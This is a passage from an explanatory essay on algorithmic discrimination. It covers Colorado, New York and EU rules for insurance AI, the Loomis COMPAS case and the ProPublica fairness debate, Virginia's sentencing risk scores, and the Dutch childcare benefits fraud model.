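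The second objection is that removing useful variables makes prices less accurate. In the example, the average gap between price and expected cost rises from $32 to $50 when the insurer removes the proxy effect, and to $80 when it equalizes the averages. The loss of accuracy should be smaller in life insurance, because the draft counted age, medical information, family history and prescription records as traditional factors and required changes only to external data. It also counted adult felony convictions as traditional, although the 2021 law lists court records as external data. That choice keeps prices more accurate but works against the law's purpose, since unequal policing affects who has a conviction.

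The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the state's aim in a letter to the commissioner, but Milliman reports that the Academy found the procedure too prescriptive and wanted insurers to have more flexibility. The life insurers' association wrote a rival draft, and the Academy (2024) commented on it the following July. Car insurers complained separately that their traditional factors, such as where a driver keeps the car, would count as external data in life insurance. Consumer groups answered that the life insurers' governance rules could apply to car insurance with almost no change.

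The Division adopted neither draft. In October 2024 it excused life insurers from describing their tests in that year's report because it had not set a test. *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended the waiver to the reports due in December 2025 and told insurers to expect to describe their tests after that. A third version, dated 10 June 2026, dropped that expectation. Its waiver covers life, car and health insurers and lasts until the Division adopts a testing rule for each, according to *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a note by the compliance firm ResourcePro.

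The most contested part of the law therefore has no agreed measure, and the state can't yet report how many models would fail. Insurers must have processes to detect unfair discrimination and must keep records of those processes, but they can choose their own methods. The law keeps what they submit confidential, so the public can't compare the results.

### Colorado's general AI law

In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law, SB 24-205, for AI systems that make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and insurance. Companies that built or used these systems would have had to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including risk management programmes and yearly impact assessments. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement during a lawsuit, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back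 AI Law* (Scace, 2026).

The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It passed the House by 57 to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), far wider margins than the insurance law had won. The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. As written, the old duties could have applied in the six months before that, so the court order had a practical effect.

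The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces the duty to prevent discrimination with duties to inform people and let them challenge decisions. As Holland & Knight (2026) explain, the risk programmes and yearly assessments are gone. The act still requires the following:

- Developers must tell the companies that use their systems what the systems are for, what kinds of data trained them and what their known limits are.
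- Companies must tell people that they use such a system in an important decision.
- After a decision that goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it.
- The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change it and must not simply defer to the system.

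These rights help more when a system has the facts wrong than when someone objects to what it infers from correct facts. The act doesn't require a company to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If a lender rejects a man because a credit report confuses him with someone else, he can have the error fixed. If the report is accurate, he can ask a person to reconsider, but that person may rely on the same statistics about borrowers like him.

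The act does not weaken existing discrimination law, so someone who suffers unlawful discrimination can still sue under it, and a court would divide the fault between the developer and the company that used the system. But only the attorney general can enforce the act's new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

The 2026 act treats an insurer as already compliant in its insurance business if the 2021 insurance law applies to it. Other insurers, such as those that sell only title insurance, must explain adverse decisions. The exemption would make more sense if the 2021 law had a working test, but that test, the law's main measure, is missing for life insurers. The insurance commissioner may fill part of the gap, since the 2026 act lets the commissioner make rules about what insurers must tell customers.

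The attorney general published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October, and the start date was still 1 January. In a letter for the hearing, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that companies would see the final rules only shortly before they had to obey them. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber wanted a grace period of at least twelve months after publication. The privacy group EPIC and two other organizations asked for stronger rules.

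### New York, Connecticut and the other regulators

New York described a test in more detail than Colorado but set no numerical thresholds. *NY's proposed AI rules seen as just the start for insurance carriers* (Bailey, 2024) reported on a draft circular letter in which the state's financial regulator told insurers to test models and variables for fairness. Under the final letter, issued in July 2024, an insurer should first assess whether its use of the data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer should assess whether it has a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation, and then whether another variable or method could meet its needs with less effect on the group. An insurer that finds such an alternative should adopt it.

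The last question can be hard to answer, as the FTC found when its fairest credit score predicted claims much less well. New York's letter does not set how much accuracy an insurer must give up, so the insurer decides first and the regulator reviews the decision later. A fixed threshold like Colorado's is easier to check, but as the example shows, it can flag a real difference in claims as discrimination.

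Most other states that have acted follow a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate. Under the bulletin, adopted in December 2023, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI. Alaska, Arkansas and Connecticut are among the states that have adopted it (NAIC, 2026). Connecticut did so in February 2024 and added a yearly certification, according to the law firm Day Pitney (2024).

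In December 2026 Connecticut proposed a stricter rule. Insurers would have to keep testing the AI they use to accept customers and handle claims, and would need a way to halt actions that nobody had authorized (Rodriguez 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The second requirement would not catch a pricing model that disadvantages one group, because such a model does what the insurer authorized.

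The NAIC is also testing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a common set of questions for state examiners to ask insurers about their systems. Sidley's *Regulatory Update* (2026) describes the tool as in its pilot phase in the spring, and Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the commissioners widened the pilot to machine learning in September. The answers could show regulators which data insurers use, but not which price differences to forbid.

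The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not include car insurance in this category, although much of the research on proxy discrimination uses car insurance data. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for biases and allow for human oversight, and an insurer must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using such a system. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

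The Act has no numerical test of fairness either. But it offers one solution to Colorado's problem with estimated race by letting providers use sensitive data, including ethnicity, under strict safeguards where they need it to detect and correct bias. An insurer whose customers provide this data could compare actual groups instead of guessing race from names.

### Disparate impact after the 2025 order

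Colorado's third condition, New York's three questions and the Workday lawsuit described below all draw on disparate impact, which the US federal government has recently turned against. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It also told the attorney general to begin repealing the regulations that applied such rules to recipients of federal money, and the Justice Department did so in December 2025.

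An executive order can't repeal a statute. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment law behind *Manhart*, and in 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Workers and tenants can still sue, but they have to find their own lawyers and evidence in cases that a federal agency might once have investigated for them.

The order changes less for insurance, because federal law had seldom applied disparate impact there. The main exception was the housing department's 2013 rule, which the department proposed in January 2026 to withdraw. States already regulated life and car insurance, so the rules in Colorado and New York do not depend on federal enforcement. A state legislature can also go further than federal law, as Colorado's did when it included outcomes in its definition of unfair discrimination.

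A hiring case tests the idea against an AI supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and argued that it was not the employer, but in 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that it could be liable as an agent of the employers that had delegated part of the hiring decision to it.

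In May 2025 the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants over 40 across the country. Their shared legal question is whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on older people, which nobody has yet proved. The evidence should be easier to gather than in Colorado, because age, unlike race, is often on file or easy to work out from the dates on a CV. The 2026 act exempts Colorado insurers in the practice of insurance, but not when they use such software to screen job applicants.

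## Risk scores in criminal justice

American judges also act on group statistics. The choice between prison and probation depends partly on whether the defendant will offend again, and many judges now see a score that predicts this from the records of past offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, counted 28 states that used such scores in sentencing and at least seven more where some counties did. In the best-known case on these scores, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), decided by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, a defendant objected that a judge had sentenced him on the basis of data about other people.

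### Eric Loomis's score

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report that the judge read before sentencing him included a printout from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe.

COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. The scores compare the defendant with a national sample and do not give the defendant's own chance of reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years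 of supervision.

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways. The first was that Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. The court replied that he could check the printout's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his twelve earlier arrests, and could argue that other facts outweighed the score. But a defendant who checks the number of arrests still cannot tell whether the formula gives them too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the judges had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had got few answers. She thought her colleagues were wrong to refuse a brief from Northpointe.

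Loomis also objected that the score described a group and that he was entitled to an individual sentence. His expert witness compared COMPAS with the way insurers sort drivers, and Northpointe acknowledged in its user guide that risk assessment "is not about prediction at the individual level". A man who has never been violent can score high for risk of violence because he is young and unemployed, was first arrested at a young age and has failed on supervision before. The court accepted that basing a sentence mainly on the score would raise a due process problem. But it thought that, alongside other evidence, the score gave the judge more complete information and so helped to make the sentence individual. Lippert-Rasmussen's account of individuality leads to the same conclusion.

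Loomis's third objection concerned sex. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis suspected that it counted being male as a risk in itself. The court held that it didn't matter which explanation was right, because a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both men and women. Data from Broward County, Florida, which did not use Northpointe's separate version for women, support the court's point about accuracy. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a 2016 study by the American investigative news organization ProPublica, 47.5% of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating.

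In *Manhart*, the pension case, accurate statistics had not been enough to justify treating men and women differently. Loomis cited a 1976 ruling in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher age for men than for women to buy weak beer, despite statistics on young men's drinking. But the Court decided that case under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked. The Wisconsin ruling therefore leaves open whether equal protection allows a court to use a score that counts sex against men.

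### What the court allowed

The court let judges consider a COMPAS score when they look for low-risk offenders to keep out of prison, when they assess whether someone can live safely in the community under supervision, and when they set the terms of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor on supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Every report that includes a score must carry these warnings:

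- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- Scores come from group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
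- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is thin, because a judge who decides that a man is too dangerous for probation has usually decided to imprison him. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to sharpen the distinction by writing that judges may "consider" a score but may not "rely" on it. Loomis lost partly because his judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The ruling is therefore clearest about scores that do not affect the sentence, which courts have little reason to use. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal.

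### Where the comparison with insurance fails

The expert's comparison with insurers is accurate about the method, since both start from the records of similar people, but the insurers' reasons for using it do not apply to courts. A defendant can't shop around or go without a sentence, so adverse selection gives courts no reason to sort people by risk. Policyholders who never claim still got protection for their premiums, but someone who spends an extra year in prison because of a predicted crime he would not have committed gets nothing in return.

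The argument from accuracy still applies, and it matters more here than in insurance. Careful drivers pay somewhat more when car insurers ignore risk, but when judges ignore it, some people become victims of crimes that a prison sentence would have prevented. The case for the scores therefore depends on whether they help judges distinguish dangerous defendants from others, and on who is harmed by the mistakes.

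### Two true accounts of the same scores

ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they were arrested again within two years. It treated a score of five or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend. The table gives its counts for Black and white defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
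| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica concluded from the second and third rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score. Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It relied on the last row, which shows that flagged Black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate.

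Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two results go together whenever the groups have different base rates. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who do not reoffend but get a flag anyway. Then

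FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates of reoffending. In each group, 60% of the people it flags reoffend and it misses 40% of reoffenders, so by these two measures it performs equally well in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
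| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer people who do not reoffend, so its false-positive rate is higher. A developer can't remove this gap by improving the formula a little, because the arithmetic holds for any tool that makes mistakes. To give Black and white defendants in Broward County the same false-positive rate, while keeping flagged people of both races equally likely to reoffend, the tool would have to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. Chouldechova thinks it may sometimes be better to let that likelihood differ by race, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each. Two people with the same score could then be treated differently because of their race, which is direct discrimination,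 as separate price lists would be in insurance.

Which inequality matters more depends on what happens to people who are flagged. A judge interpreting a score of eight needs it to mean the same for everyone, while the people harmed by errors care how often they happen. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives everyone who is flagged the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum were twelve months and the minimum were no time, Black defendants in Broward who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a flag led to drug treatment or help with finding work, the same Black defendants would get more help. ProPublica's figures are therefore a stronger objection to using COMPAS for detention than to using it for planning services.

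The base rates are also less certain than the arithmetic, because they count arrests and many offenders are never caught. In 2015 American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose 60% of both groups in the example commit another crime, but police arrest five in six of these offenders in one group and half in the other. The records would then show base rates of 50% and 30%, and a tool trained on them would look accurate because it would be tested on the same arrests. Nobody knows how much of the gap in Broward arose this way. Any part that did is a clear case of Hellman's complaint about compounding injustice, because heavier policing in the past would become a reason for longer detention now.

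A risk score can produce racial disparities even if its formula leaves out race. *Managing risk, managing race* (Wiggins, 2013) reports that in the first half of the twentieth century, American officials used race openly in risk assessments for prisons and parole, as insurers did in their tables. COMPAS does not ask about race, but ProPublica reported that its formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job. Chouldechova found that among people in Broward who did not reoffend, the odds of being flagged were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants, even after adjusting for age, sex, earlier arrests and the seriousness of the charge.

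### Evidence about the person

Loomis's complaint about group data resembles an old puzzle about proof. Suppose 1,000 people attend a rodeo, but the organizers sold only 300 tickets. They pick a spectator at random and sue him for the price of a seat. A civil court asks only whether the claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 70% chance that he got in without paying. Yet most people think he should win. If he should lose, so should everyone else in the stands, including the 300 who paid. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this gatecrasher case famous in 1977. Psychologists have also found this reluctance to hold the spectator liable in experiments, according to Lewis Ross, a philosopher who has surveyed the explanations for it.

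The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, posed the same problem for criminal law. Two men independently fire shotguns at a third man, whom they both hate. One fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. Nobody can tell whose pellet it was, so there is a 95% chance it came from the first man. In a survey she cites, more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or less. Thomson still thought it wrong to convict the first man of murder, though he is plainly guilty of attempted murder.

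Thomson argued that the pellet count lacks the right causal connection with what happened. In another of her cases, a taxi forces a woman off the road at night, and Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis in town. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the witness may think so because it was red. But Red Cab's market share would be the same whichever company's taxi had caused the crash. A jury that convicts on such a figure may be right, but only by luck, like someone who insists that a lottery ticket will lose. Because a verdict leads to a penalty, Thomson thought jurors need something closer to a guarantee that they are right.

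Thomson's opponents reply that requiring causal evidence makes verdicts worse. Eyewitnesses are often mistaken, and a court that trusts a witness who is right four times in five but rejects a 95% statistic will punish more innocent people. Thomson accepted these facts but denied that they answered her argument, because she valued causal evidence for a reason other than its reliability. She admitted that it was very hard to say why such evidence should matter so much. The objection is serious, because having the right kind of evidence does little to help an innocent person who is convicted on it.

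Another reply is that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since people believe witnesses only because witnesses are usually right. Schauer's defence of generalization rests on a similar idea. Thomson answered that a jury can use statistics to decide how confident to be that the colour of the taxi caused the witness's belief, but it still relies on that causal link. She did not object to statistical evidence as such. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in race from the local population, the difference suggests an intention to discriminate, which would also explain why the employer turned down a particular applicant.

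David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered a more practical explanation in 2012. If the court makes every spectator pay because most of the crowd climbed the fence, nobody has a reason to buy a ticket. Punishment can deter people only if their actions affect whether they are punished. Their argument does not depend on Thomson's idea of luck, and it is strongest against scores based on facts that a defendant can no longer change, such as age at first arrest.

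### Judging the past and predicting the future

A court can look for traces of a past act, such as the rodeo or the shooting, but a crime that hasn't happened yet has left none. Thomson's account does allow causal evidence about future events. If Red Cab's drivers had got drunk at a company party that evening, the party would help to explain the crash. By this standard, a defendant's threat against a former partner is evidence about him in particular, but his being unmarried is not, unless it somehow makes him more likely to offend.

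The demand for individual evidence is strongest at trial, where the state has to prove what the defendant did and the conduct of similar people should not count as evidence. It is weaker at sentencing, because judges have always considered what a defendant might do in the future. A judge without a risk score still makes a prediction, based on an impression of earlier defendants that nobody can inspect. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to predict more accurately than professionals.

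An insurer has to set some price, and any price implies a prediction, but a judge can ignore the future and give the sentence that the crime deserves. The Wisconsin court listed four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping offenders away from the public. A risk score may help with segregation, and COMPAS also assesses needs such as treatment. But a risk score has no bearing on how much punishment someone deserves for what he has done.

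One compromise is to let a low score shorten a sentence but never let a high score lengthen it beyond what the crime deserves. This protects defendants from being punished for crimes they are only predicted to commit. It does not remove the inequality in the Broward figures, because 77% of white defendants who stayed out of trouble had low scores that would qualify them for leniency, compared with 55% of Black defendants who did.

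### What judges did with the scores in Virginia

Virginia adopted a risk score for sentencing nonviolent offenders. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime, and to free prison beds it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders and drew up a checklist that gave points for the type of offence, sex, age, employment, marital status and criminal record. From July 2002, the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment for anyone convicted of a drug offence, theft or fraud who scored below a cut-off. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

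Stevenson and Doleac first compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the score influenced judges, although fewer than half of all people recommended for an alternative got one.

Stevenson and Doleac then compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after 2002. The overall rate of imprisonment did not change, because judges gave low scorers less time and high scorers more. If the scores had helped judges identify dangerous offenders, reoffending should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. These results were disappointing after a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which had suggested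 that using an algorithm to decide whom to detain before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without raising the jail population.

Age is part of the explanation. Young people reoffend more often, so the checklist gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young offenders as less to blame. After the scores were introduced, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older offenders, and their sentences grew by 12% on the same comparison. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increases would have been 15 points and 53%. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

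The apparent failure to use information may therefore have been a judgment about what offenders deserve. *Young and Dangerous*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, argues that giving young people longer sentences for the same conduct contradicts centuries of criminal law. The defence of age-based insurance prices, that they even out over a lifetime, doesn't apply to sentencing, because a man given extra years in prison at 19 doesn't get them back by being a low risk at 60.

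Racial gaps in sentencing widened in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants scored higher and partly because judges used their discretion to treat high-scoring white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Across the state, the gaps did not measurably widen, though the data could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences.

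The study covers one state and a simple checklist from the early 2000s, so newer tools might do better. But Stevenson and Doleac's attempt at a better model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended, and they cite research in which tools with only two inputs predicted as well as COMPAS.

Recent evidence suggests that judges also use scores to justify what they already want to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. These judges selectively cited scores in pretrial hearings to make harsh decisions look legitimate, under pressure from heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but they point to a danger that Wisconsin's warnings do not address. The warnings are meant to stop judges from trusting scores too much, but a judge can cite a score to justify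 a decision already made without trusting it. Loomis's judge later said that he turned to COMPAS after weighing the other factors, and that it supported his evaluation.

### The European ban

Since 2 February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's traits and characteristics. The preamble ties the ban to the presumption of innocence and lists nationality, place of residence, debts and type of car among these characteristics. Police may not, for instance, use software that flags a man as a likely burglar solely because of his address and debts. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

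The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. This comes close to Thomson's requirement. Unlike a postcode, a fingerprint or a suspicious payment can be such a fact, because the crime would explain it.

The word "solely" probably puts a tool like COMPAS outside the ban, because COMPAS scores people whom the police have already arrested or a court has convicted, and it relies heavily on their criminal records. Systems that assess the risk of offending or reoffending without relying only on profiling are in the Act's high-risk class, as are pricing models for life and health insurance, so the same postponed duties will apply to them from December 2027. It is uncertain whether a paper-style checklist like Virginia's would count as AI under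 the Act, even though it makes the same inference from the same kind of data.

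## Fraud scores for welfare claims in the Netherlands

Welfare agencies use group inference to decide whose claims to check. In the Netherlands, checks on childcare benefits pushed families into debt and poverty, and the government resigned over them in January 2021. A risk score had selected some of the parents for checks. People now often cite the affair as a warning about algorithms in government, but the score was only one of several causes.

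### The risk model

The Dutch state helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. The benefits office, then a branch of the tax authority, paid in advance and checked later, so parents who had claimed too much had to pay money back. Paying before checking made fraud easy. One gang brought people over from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The office increasingly focused on fraud.

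From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration ran a risk model every month before paying out childcare and housing benefits. According to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new or changed application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. The more an application resembled the incorrect ones, the closer its score came to 1. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand. Staff put the number of checks at 100 a month, but the total of about 26,000 childcare applications works out at more than 300 a month.

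One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax authority said it had used this since 2013, and the regulator could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018. Being foreign raised the score but could not make it high on its own. The office had some reason to consider nationality, because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to receive the benefit. But the model did not test for lawful residence, so a German nurse entitled to the benefit would have received a higher risk score than a Dutch colleague with otherwise identical data. The regulator called this discriminatory because the office could have used a less intrusive method. The office had already dropped the indicator, but only because it no longer improved the predictions.

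Dropping that indicator may not have removed its effect. A 2022 analysis found that another indicator, "age–BSN", also discriminated, and that the people selected were often single, poor and not Dutch. The BSN is the Dutch citizen service number, which residents get at birth or when they first register, so a recent number can be a proxy for immigration.

A high score did not itself cut anyone's benefit, but new applicants had to wait for their money while an official reviewed the claim. Existing claimants kept their old amount during the review. The official usually asked for documents but could not see which indicators had raised the score. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that the model had no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias. It also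 found that officials had confused mistakes with fraud, because the office had built the model to find applications likely to contain errors.

### Harm from the score and harm from the rules

The worst consequences came from a rule that did not involve algorithms. Until late 2019, the office treated entitlement under the childcare law as all-or-nothing. Suppose a nursery charged €10,000 a year, of which the state paid €8,000 and the parent owed €2,000. If the parent could prove paying only €1,900, the office could reclaim the whole €8,000. Some parents had to repay thousands of euros over small errors or missing papers.

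Officials could also label a debt as the result of "intent or gross negligence", and the parent could then lose the right to pay in instalments. Of the childcare applications the model selected, 12% led to this label, compared with less than 1% of the selected housing applications. The same kind of model selected both, so the difference probably came from the rules. For some periods, any debt above a set amount automatically received the label.

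*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the benefits office that two professors reviewed, examined whether officials were harsher after a high score. The office's staff went through 2,400 files, half from the model and half from other checks. For childcare, the comparison group was parents whom the office had checked only because they received a large benefit.

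| Childcare files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the sample | 600 | 600 |
| Officials asked for evidence | 448 | 499 |
| Parent did not answer fully | 221 | 197 |
| Officials then sent a reminder | 71 | 14 |
| Officials marked the parent for future checks | 233 | 186 |
| State later recognised the parent as a victim (of 500) | 146 | 145 |

Officials treated parents badly whether the model had picked them or the office had picked them for the size of their benefit. The law required a reminder before officials stopped a benefit, but most parents who had not answered fully never got one. Both groups were equally likely to be recognised as victims. The main difference was that officials more often marked the model's picks for future checks.

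However, the study can't show that the score was sound. It sampled equal numbers of files with each outcome, from a stopped benefit to a raised one, so it can't show whether the people the model picked lost their benefits more often. It also did not examine whether the model had picked the right people.

The model selected more than 80,000 people, about 5,500 of whom were later recognised as victims. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), first written for MIT Technology Review, puts the number of wrongly accused parents at nearly 35,000, most of them migrants or migrants' children. On these figures, the model selected fewer than one in six of the wrongly accused parents. Officials reached others by investigating childcare agencies they suspected of organised fraud, where they also searched by nationality.

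The score itself did harm by delaying payments and leading officials to check poor and foreign parents disproportionately often. But the checks were ruinous because of the repayment rule. Picking parents by lottery would have spread the same debts more evenly without making them smaller.

### Fines and compensation

In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The following April it fined the tax authority €3.7 million over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, many of them wrongly labelled as fraudsters (Associated Press, *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list*, 2022). The tax authority had no legal basis for the list, and some of the information on it was false or out of date.

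Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive at least €30,000. *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (Hart van Nederland, 2026) cites a June 2026 report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 people. Their compensation comes to at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. Senior officials had ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims. Because of these mistakes, the number of recognised victims, including in the table above, is a rough measure of harm.

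By the summer of 2026 the government had finished nearly all its full assessments and was settling claims for further damages. It wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but Hart van Nederland reported in September that the main foundation handling these claims was settling about 300 a month and needed to settle at least 675 (*Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026). The state may have to pay more, because in November a court in The Hague held it liable for harm to the children of one victim, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

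### How checks produce their own evidence

Fraud records contain only the fraud that somebody looked for. Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 families claiming a benefit, and 4% of the families in each group claim too much. Officials check three times as many families in group B as in group A, choose them at random within each group, and catch every false claim they check.

| | Group A | Group B |
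|---|---|---|
| Families who claim too much | 400 | 400 |
| Families checked | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| False claims found | 40 | 120 |
| Found per 100 families | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Found per 100 checks | 4 | 4 |

A model that treats every unchecked claim as honest will estimate that group B cheats three times as often as group A. If officials then divide next year's 4,000 checks in proportion to recorded fraud, they will again check 1,000 families in group A and 3,000 in group B. They will get the same figures, which will seem to confirm the estimate. If they check only the highest scores, as the Dutch office did, all 4,000 checks may go to group B. Officials will then record 160 false claims in group B and none in group A.

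An analyst who counts only checked claims avoids this mistake, because both groups have the same fraud rate per check. But that works only if officials choose whom to check at random within each group. If they check people who look suspicious, the rate partly reflects their suspicions. Random checks in every group would give a fair comparison, but they would bother more people who have done nothing wrong.

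Nobody can say how much feedback of this kind affected the Dutch model, because the 2022 analysis found that the model's selections could no longer be reconstructed. The office's strict rules may also have distorted the examples. Officials lowered or stopped 60% to 70% of the benefits they checked, in some cases only because parents had failed to answer a letter. If such cases went back into the model as examples of incorrect applications, it learned to find people who struggle with paperwork.

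### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, the year the childcare affair reached national politics, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Until 2007, the city had visited every applicant, which avoided group inference but burdened everyone. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors among them.

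For *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw and obtained the algorithm's code. Privacy law prevented the journalists from seeing applicants' records, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier figures, but the overall findings held.

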